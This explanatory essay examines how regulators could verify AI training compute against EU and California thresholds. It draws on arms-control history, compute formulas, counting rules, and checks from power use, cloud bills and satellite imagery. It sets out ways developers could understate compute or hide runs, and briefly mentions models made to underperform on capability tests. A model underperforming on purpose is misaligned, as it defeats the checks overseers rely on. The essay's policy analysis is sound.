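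The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. Counting by type would not have worked because the two had an identical first stage (the lowest section, which lifts the missile off the ground). Treating that stage as proof of a banned missile would have made every SS-25 a false alarm, while ignoring it could have let SS-20s go undetected. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that inspectors instead used radiation detectors, because the two missiles gave off different neutron signatures.

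Help Net Security argues that AI has no equivalent of the neutron reading, since a model's weights and code give no outward sign of how it will behave. It suggests starting with compute, which can be measured. But compute measurements have the same weakness as the shared first stage, because a large training run for a prohibited model can draw the same power and use the same chips as one for a permitted model.

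### Deterrence

A check that catches only some violations can still prevent most of them if the penalty is large enough. If p is the probability of detection and F the penalty, a developer that cares only about money will comply when

p × F > G

Suppose lying to the authorities about a safety test is worth 50 million to a developer, in dollars or euros. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover, so one with a turnover of €20 billion would risk €600 million, and a chance of detection above 8.3% (50 / 600) would deter it. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the developer would still gain $49 million from a single violation even if the state were certain to discover it. The fine alone would deter the lie only if the state could prove more than 50 separate violations.

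This comparison leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and reputational damage, any of which could matter more than California's fine. It also assumes the maximum EU fine, and the Commission can impose less. Still, better detection can't make up for a penalty that is smaller than the gain. The A800 is the extreme case because selling it was legal, so F was zero and Nvidia could announce what it was doing.

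False alarms weaken deterrence if a regulator punishes flagged developers without investigating further. An honest developer then faces an expected fine of f × F and a dishonest one d × F, so cheating raises the expected fine by only (d − f) × F, or 80% of the fine with the error rates above. If the check flagged true and false declarations equally often, cheating would not raise the expected fine at all.

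States can't fine each other, so the penalty for breaking a treaty is whatever the other side does in response. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two countries needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake.

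Suppose that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. With three inspections, the chance of catching at least one test would be about 28%. With seven, it would be about 55%. Whether either is enough depends on how much a country would gain from five secret tests, how badly it would suffer if caught, and how much risk its rival would accept.

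Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, similarly says that both numbers in the real negotiations were political judgements about tolerable uncertainty, and that neither came from a technical expert. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was reason enough to reject one, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspections.

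A verifier also needs to discover a prohibited training run before the developer has finished the model and copied it. After that, a penalty may discourage the next run but can't undo the first. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that increase in steps, such as more inspections followed by the loss of market access.

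### Assurance and secrecy

The Soviet Union had a reason to resist more inspections even if it never meant to cheat, because inspectors can also spy. Daley argues that AI will make this conflict between inspection and secrecy worse. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work.

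The severity of the problem depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley borrows its comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to confuse with anything else, with biotechnology, where a fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places AI data centers between the two. They are easy to find, but the same chips may serve commercial customers and intelligence agencies.

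Daley thinks better monitoring technology could make this problem worse, because software that is better at spotting a hidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same data, including data a rival stored years earlier. A country that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which further increase the fear of spying.

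This account of how negotiations could fail is plausible, but it holds only if more assurance requires more exposure. The missile treaty is evidence against that. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the 1987 treaty possible. They accept that transparency and security conflict, but think engineers can reduce the conflict. One of their schemes would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and use a separate data center that both countries had inspected to process the sensitive information without revealing it. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today but that it should be possible after five years of serious effort, so their answer to Daley is not yet a working system.

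If hardware sent a rival one yes-or-no report a week on whether a data center had stayed within the limit, it would disclose at most 52 bits of information a year, vastly less than a full set of computer logs. But even a few bits can be valuable. Daley warns that a series of such reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The harm depends on how much the reports add to what the rival could already find out, which may be modest for a data center that is visible from space.

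Daley proposes designing checks so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected country can confirm what the monitor collected and kept. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants rivals to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for nuclear tests, although that took two decades. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

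All of this assumes that both countries want an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that arms control suits AI at all, because it sees AI as a general-purpose technology and thinks the countries are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy. Daley's argument depends on both countries wanting an agreement. He says that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, and that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

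The conflict is less severe when a regulator checks a company. The secrets are mostly commercial, and the European Commission isn't the developer's military rival. The developer also has less power to refuse than a government, which can decline to sign a treaty. The developer can lobby for narrower duties or stay out of the European market, but once the law applies, it can't freely refuse the Commission's request for information.

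## Training compute: what is counted and how

Lawmakers set compute thresholds because they worry about harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They can't observe that risk, so they take a model's capability as a sign of it. Capability is hard to measure before anyone has trained the model, so they take training compute as a sign of capability. Outsiders can't watch the operations either, so a verifier looks for signs of the compute, such as the number of chips and how long they ran:

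risk ← capability ← training compute ← chips, running time and records

A threshold can fail at any of these links. Erben and colleagues say the relationship between capability and risk is poorly understood, and point out that it can change even when a model doesn't, because people build defences and adapt to what AI can do. Researchers have much more evidence about the link between compute and capability.

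### Compute as a sign of capability

Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Compute correlates more weakly with a model's average score across many tests and is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This is a problem for regulators, because many of the dangers that concern them come from a model's ability to do particular tasks, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

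When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of total training compute, according to an article by Google DeepMind staff and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Developers have since come to rely more on other ways of making models capable, some of which add little to the total.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of this stage and 71% after 8,000 steps. The stage used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, where GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. It thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but this comparison is less certain because Epoch AI is guessing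 that o1-high started from GPT-4o. o1-high also reasons for longer before it answers, so some of its gain came from compute used when answering, which training totals don't include.

Distillation uses the outputs of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Meta later used the method for its smaller Llama 4 models. A student can therefore be much more capable than its own training compute suggests.

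Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Generating this text for the phi-4 model took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, though Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

Customers can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by giving it tools, such as web search and code execution. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, on the same training compute. Erben and colleagues leave gains from tools outside the threshold because such gains usually arise after the developer has handed the model over.

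All this counts heavily against using 10^25 FLOP to mark a fixed level of capability, but less against using it as Erben and colleagues would, only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks the strongest capabilities will probably continue to appear where developers use the most compute. The threshold also isn't final under the AI Act, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

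Compute is useful for deciding which developers to examine, as long as the count includes most of what makes models capable. Regulators could instead test capability directly, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose.

### Two formulas

The official instructions for counting are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began to apply. An annex, *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives two formulas. One starts from the chips:

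C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips actually achieved.

The other starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, here meaning the model's weights, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

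Meta described its Llama 3.1 405B model in unusual detail in a 2024 paper. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula ignores the extra computation needed to relate each token to many others in long passages. Erben and colleagues report a calculation that includes it and gives 4.06 × 10^25, which differs from the formula's result by only about 6%.

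For the chip formula, suppose an outsider knows only that Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so together they could perform at most 1.62 × 10^19 operations a second. Erben and colleagues say that the largest training runs usually last two to four months, at a utilisation of 20% to 60%. The formula then gives these totals:

| Length of run | Utilisation | Training compute |
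|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20% | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 90 days | 40% | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 120 days | 60% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest total is six times the lowest, but all of them are above the EU's threshold, so the outsider could have concluded from the chip count alone that this model probably fell under the stricter rules. To match the 3.8 × 10^25 from the other formula, the chips would have had to run for 27 days at full speed, or 68 days at 40% utilisation, which is a plausible length for such a run.

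When developers disclose all the inputs to both formulas, the two estimates are usually close. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models.

The two methods can also give very different results, as one of the Commission's examples suggests. The annex estimates that a language model with one billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 H100 chip-hours and an assumed 50% utilisation. By the parameter formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times the largest training set that the annex gives for any other model. The chips may have run well below 50% utilisation, or spent much of the time on work that the formula omits, such as running a teacher model. The Commission only wanted a rough figure here, to justify its separate 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models,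 but near a legal limit the assumed utilisation could determine whether a model exceeds it.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). If the chip formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 and the parameter formula gives 0.86 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Erben's annex says harmonic mean instead, which hardly matters for estimates this close. The Commission lets providers use any method, provided they believe the result is accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. A provider could therefore report 0.86 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, if it honestly thought that estimate was the better one.

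A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so P should include only the active parameters. Chips can perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so H has to match the number format the developer used. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number of bits.

Erben and colleagues adopt the same principle but oddly suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simple additions. For a training run the size of Llama's, that would cut the total from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24, well below the EU threshold. But they derive the 0.16 from how much energy the operations use, which is a poor measure of how many operations there are, because an addition counts as an operation however little energy it uses.

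### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which computations a developer has to include. A recital to the AI Act says that cumulative training compute covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Four documents give more specific rules for what to count, and they differ considerably.

Erben and colleagues count computation by default if it directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters, and exclude other work by stated criteria. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it either updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

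The Commission starts from a broader rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, but it lists several exclusions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, mostly covers what to leave out or approximate.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the Forum's exclusions would create loopholes. They propose counting everything a developer spends on a project, with two main exemptions. These are open resources the developer gets free from others and work it does only to reduce risks to society.

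| | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude if they only taught people something | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Exclude if other models could reuse it | No rule | Count unless the data is public | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Exclude | No rule | Exclude | Count |
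| Merged models | Count a shared base once, plus each model's own training | Count all if the developer then trains them together | Count | Count, except free open models from others |
| Later fine-tuning | Count | No specific rule | Count | Count unless it only reduces risk |
| Recomputation | No rule | Exclude | Exclude | Count |

Recomputation is probably the easiest of these to settle. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward calculation takes two more operations per parameter and token, so recomputation can increase the total by up to a third. Casper and colleagues object to excluding it, but it doesn't change the resulting model, and counting it would mostly penalise developers that are short of memory.

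Sources disagree about whether to count discarded training runs. The Forum excludes them because the final model doesn't explicitly include any information from them. Erben and colleagues compare them to earlier research, which also helps later models without counting toward their totals. Casper and colleagues reply that developers sometimes train several versions of a model and keep the best one, so training the rejected versions was part of producing the final model. The Commission applies this reasoning to synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to make the selection. The same reasoning seems to apply to a developer that trains ten models and releases one, but the guidelines don't address that case.

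Erben and colleagues argue against counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, because a company that generates its own text would then have a higher total than one that buys the same text. Auditors would also struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a model had written. They make an exception for data that depends on the model being trained, as with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

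The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the recital requires, but exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it is hard to distinguish from other public data. A developer could apparently publish its own synthetic dataset and then exclude the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with open models and suggest still counting resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the new model.

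Excluding teacher models could hide the most compute. Erben and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that nobody can measure how much of a teacher's compute benefits the student. They would still count the operations used to run the teacher if its outputs are specific to the student's training. Casper and colleagues say that the direct costs of less than $6 million reported by DeepSeek-V3's developer left out the cost of training R1, the stronger model that served as its teacher. Regulators who know about a teacher have reason to suspect that the student is stronger than its own compute total suggests, but they may not know about a teacher that the developer never releases.

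The rules for counting compute in combined models could also let developers hide some of it. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule on integrating existing weights appears to give 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could hide compute under their rule by combining a large model with many slightly smaller ones. They see no evidence that developers do this, and would change the rule if developers started.

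Casper and colleagues exempt pure safety work, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because techniques that make a model safer often also make it more capable. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but not safety training.

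At recent scales, this dispute may matter less than it seems. For Tülu 405B, one stage of preference training, which steers a model toward answers people find useful, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. An exemption would be more valuable if developers could describe a large reinforcement learning stage as safety work, so Casper and colleagues want an auditable justification for each exemption.

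Erben and colleagues also let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if they make up less than 20% of the total combined, unless the regulator asks about them. They chose 20% because it is about as large as the error in the estimates. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning made up about a sixth of its training compute, so it would have fallen within the allowance despite its large effect on the model's mathematics score.

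### The same model above and below 10^25

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run. The developer also trained a larger teacher model, which wrote some of the training text, and threw away several early versions of the student:

| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 7.5 |
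| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.9 |
| Discarded runs | 1.5 |
| Recomputation | 2.5 |
| Training the teacher | 20.0 |

Erben and colleagues would count the first two items, for a total of 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. The Forum's brief has no rule on synthetic data or teachers, so a developer following it could get the same figure. The Commission would add the synthetic data and get 10.4 × 10^24, just above the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count everything and get 34.4 × 10^24, more than three times the threshold.

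If the developer published its synthetic data, the Commission's total would apparently also fall to 8.5 × 10^24, and the model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though its weights were unchanged.

The 30% margin could also decide the case. The Commission measures the margin as a share of the estimate, so an estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 is within 30% of the true 10.4 × 10^24. The provider would still have to believe its estimate, so it couldn't knowingly subtract 30%. But where several assumptions about utilisation or discarded data are reasonable, it has a motive to choose those that give a lower figure.

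Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that explain each estimate and exclusion, so that a regulator could see a table like the one above instead of a single total. They would also add a separate threshold for development cost. A developer can avoid a compute threshold by paying people to write training data, which is expensive but uses no compute, instead of generating synthetic data, which is cheap but uses a lot. Having both thresholds would make it less useful to switch between the two kinds of data.

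Erben and colleagues doubt that cost thresholds are worthwhile. They cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, but the price of compute falls every year, and nobody has settled whether the cost of a model should include salaries and failed experiments. This resembles the question of whether to count discarded runs, so a cost threshold would need its own list of what to include and exclude.

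### The proposal to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and that the regulator can properly examine only a limited number. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, which mostly shows how hard the number is to predict.

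A threshold of 10^26 would match the figure in California's law and exclude Llama 3.1 405B. It would also exclude the model in the example above under all four sets of rules, but the same disputes would then arise over larger models.

Improvements in training methods are an argument for lowering the threshold, but Erben and colleagues would do so only as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They would rather have the Commission designate dangerous smaller models individually. This works only if the Commission notices those models, and the compute threshold was meant to help it do that.

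Raising the threshold once wouldn't work for long either. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will grow tenfold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also considered tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute, but developers could then influence the threshold through what they chose to disclose.

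The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But on 9 April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The EU amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. The amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, so 10^25 appears to remain the threshold.

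## Checking compute from records and physical traces

Regulators can check a developer's compute figure against existing evidence, such as cloud bills, electricity records, satellite images and what employees know. This requires no new equipment in the data center. But most of this evidence only indicates how much a developer could have computed, so regulators still have to work out how much of that capacity was used for one model.

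### Comparing a developer's own estimates

The easiest check compares a developer's two estimates of training compute, one based on its chips and the other on the size of the model and its training data. The Commission can request the inputs to both. Erben and colleagues would treat it as evidence of non-compliance if the estimates differed by more than a factor of 10 or didn't fit the other details the developer disclosed.

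Honest estimates of training compute can differ by up to a factor of 2, so a regulator has to tolerate gaps of that size, but this lets a developer underreport a model that is just over a threshold. Suppose a model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its developer reports 0.9 × 10^25, just below the EU threshold. The true total is only 1.7 times the reported one, so a regulator that investigated only gaps larger than a factor of 2 would let the report pass, even if its own estimate were accurate. If it investigated only gaps larger than a factor of 10, the developer could report the same figure for a model that took up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

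A dishonest developer can also make its two estimates agree exactly. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation. If it reports 15 trillion tokens and 24% utilisation, both formulas give 0.9 × 10^25, and 24% is within the normal range of 20% to 60%. The comparison will mostly catch mistakes and careless lies. Erben and colleagues admit that it can't detect fraud, because the regulator has only the developer's own numbers to compare.

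Asking for more detailed records helps up to a point. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so a log for every chip would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages instead, such as the average number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time. These are much easier to read, but they are also easier to falsify because a developer has fewer numbers to change.

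How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If the EU mainly wants to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, missing one at 1.5 × 10^25 does little harm. A developer with a 10^26 model would have to understate its compute more than tenfold to get below the threshold, a gap that is much harder to hide.

### What electricity use implies

Electricity use provides a third estimate of compute. The AI Act requires providers to include a model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation, and Erben and colleagues suggest using such figures to infer how many hours the chips ran. A power company's meter readings would be better evidence, since they don't come from the developer.

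Take a data center that draws 100 MW and uses about 1.4 kW per chip, including the chip's share of the other equipment. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that, then:

100,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips

71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.84 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 / (2.84 × 10^19) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days

The speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100 working on 16-bit numbers. The power per chip is less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes about 1 kW. The general allowances in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for servers, cooling and other equipment would raise the H100's rated 700 watts to between 1.5 and 1.7 kW.

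Newer chips do much more computation with the same power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Meta's Los Lunas site at 118 MW and 53,100 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which match 134,000 H100s. Epoch AI measures chips' speed on 8-bit numbers because it believes most of the largest training runs now use them. Chips process these about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, Los Lunas would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days. Someone who knew only the site's power draw and assumed it used H100s working on 16-bit numbers would estimate 34 days.

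The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 MW of power and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. On the same assumptions as for Los Lunas, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day, so SpaceXAI clearly could train a model above either the EU or the California threshold.

But a regulator can't tell from power use what the chips were doing. If the 71,000 chips in the example spent a tenth of the 41 days training a model and the rest answering customers' questions, the model would have taken 10^25 FLOP, but the electricity bill could be much the same as if they had spent all 41 days training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think these workloads would probably be difficult to tell apart by power consumption if a government were trying to hide a training run.

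Energy records wouldn't expose the false report of 0.9 × 10^25 either. On H100s, the real run would take about 10.4 million chip-hours and 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The false report implies the same number of chip-hours, because the developer understated the chips' utilisation but reported their running time truthfully. Chips that really ran at the reported 24% utilisation might draw somewhat less power, but uncertainty about power per chip could easily hide the difference.

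Energy records are better for ruling out claims about training compute than for confirming them. A site that drew 10 MW for 41 days could not have trained a model using 10^26 FLOP on H100s at any plausible utilisation. To draw that conclusion, a regulator would need to know which chips the site had and whether the developer used other sites for the same model.

### Cloud bills and customer names

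Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies already record each customer's usage for billing and performance monitoring. According to Erben and colleagues, a customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for long enough was probably running a large training job. More detailed data, such as the traffic between chips, would help identify the type of work and estimate its size.

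Suppose a bill shows that a customer rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the chips would have performed between 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the customer declares a model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it has to explain why the chips ran at only 9% of their peak speed, or what else they were doing. The customer may have a good explanation, since the bill only sets an upper limit on the training run and the chips may have spent most of the time on experiments. But the cloud company had no reason to understate the bill, and the regulator can check the customer's explanation against the company's other records.

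Cloud companies could also identify their largest customers to the authorities, much as banks do under money-laundering laws. Such a scheme might record who ultimately owns the customer and what it wants the chips for. Regulators would then know whom to ask, which is especially useful for finding undeclared runs, although a customer's identity doesn't show how much compute went into a model.

A 2023 US executive order would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models on their chips, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the United States needs a similar requirement to enforce its existing chip policies, because without one the government can't know how China is using its computing power.

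The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company verifies that notice before providing the chips. Unlike a bill, which arrives after the computing is done, this check could stop an undeclared run before it starts.

### Owned, split and foreign computing

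Cloud records are much less useful when the developer owns the cloud. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data center with the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, all owned by Google, and lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively. If Google's cloud business vouched for a figure from Google's AI laboratory, a regulator would have two sets of records from one company rather than independent evidence. Two sets are still better than one, because different staff keep them and would all have to join in a lie.

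AI developers sometimes use data centers owned by competitors. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. As a competitor, SpaceXAI would have little reason to cover for Anthropic. But Anthropic also uses Amazon's New Carlisle site, so a regulator checking Anthropic's total compute would need records from at least two owners.

A developer could deliberately spread its work over several cloud providers. Suppose it rented 4,000 H100s from each of five providers for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, each provider would supply about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25, while the total would be 4.1 × 10^25. If each provider reported only customers that exceeded the threshold, the regulator would receive no reports about this developer. It would need reports on much smaller customers, and it would have to add up their compute by owner, in case the developer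 had rented through subsidiaries.

Splitting a single run this way is harder than using one site, because the chips have to exchange data over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect cheaters to try it if an agreement bans large runs, and suggest that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train a large model together. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that training across several data centers will soon reduce efficiency only slightly. Some kinds of splitting are already easy. A developer can generate synthetic data on one company's chips and train on another's, since the two jobs don't have to run at the same time.

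The biggest obstacle for the EU may be that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore think that mandatory access to cloud records would require either enforcing EU law abroad or cooperating with other governments, such as that of the United States. They suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove compliance. This would be fairly cheap for an honest developer, but a dishonest one could choose not to ask. That refusal would look suspicious if most of its competitors did ask.

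The UN board warns that developers could get around checks built into hardware by renting chips in other jurisdictions. Renting abroad would also get around a rule that applied only to domestic cloud companies.

### Finding data centers from outside

Satellites can photograph a site without a foreign government's permission, and anyone can buy the images. Epoch AI's researchers combine these images with building permits and company statements to estimate the size of AI data centers. They look for three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

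The cooling equipment is the most informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using a model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies almost exactly the same capacity.

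Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though its cooling model could in theory be off by a factor of 2. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Errors can be much larger when someone misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

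Estimating computing capacity from power use adds another source of error, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its view of which chips Huawei had installed at its Wuhu site. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the computing estimate fell from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000.

Smaller data centers are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what sites of different sizes look like from outside, and combining their descriptions with the power calculations above gives a rough idea of what a developer could do with a site that nobody noticed:

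| Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP on H100s, 16-bit | Time to 10^25 FLOP on B300s, 8-bit | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 41 days | 13 days | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building this small |
| 1 MW | 13 months | 4 months | Units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 0.1 MW | 11 years | 3.5 years | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. They rely on a program that recognises data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. A 10 MW limit is uncomfortably high for enforcing the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a 1 MW site full of current chips could reach in about four months. It is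 good enough for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which even a 10 MW site of B300s would need more than four months to reach.

Power lines can help reveal large data centers, which normally need a big connection to the grid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, notes that even publicly available satellite images show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power. It also says governments are likely to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But a foreign power company would have to cooperate, and a developer can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity.

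A steady 10 MW load doesn't prove that a site runs AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 MW, and many factories also run around the clock. They find electricity records most useful when combined with satellite images, since the records can show unusual power use in a building that looks ordinary.

All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. Sales data don't rule one out either. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips they count worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. More research could probably trace much of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips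 would still be unaccounted for.

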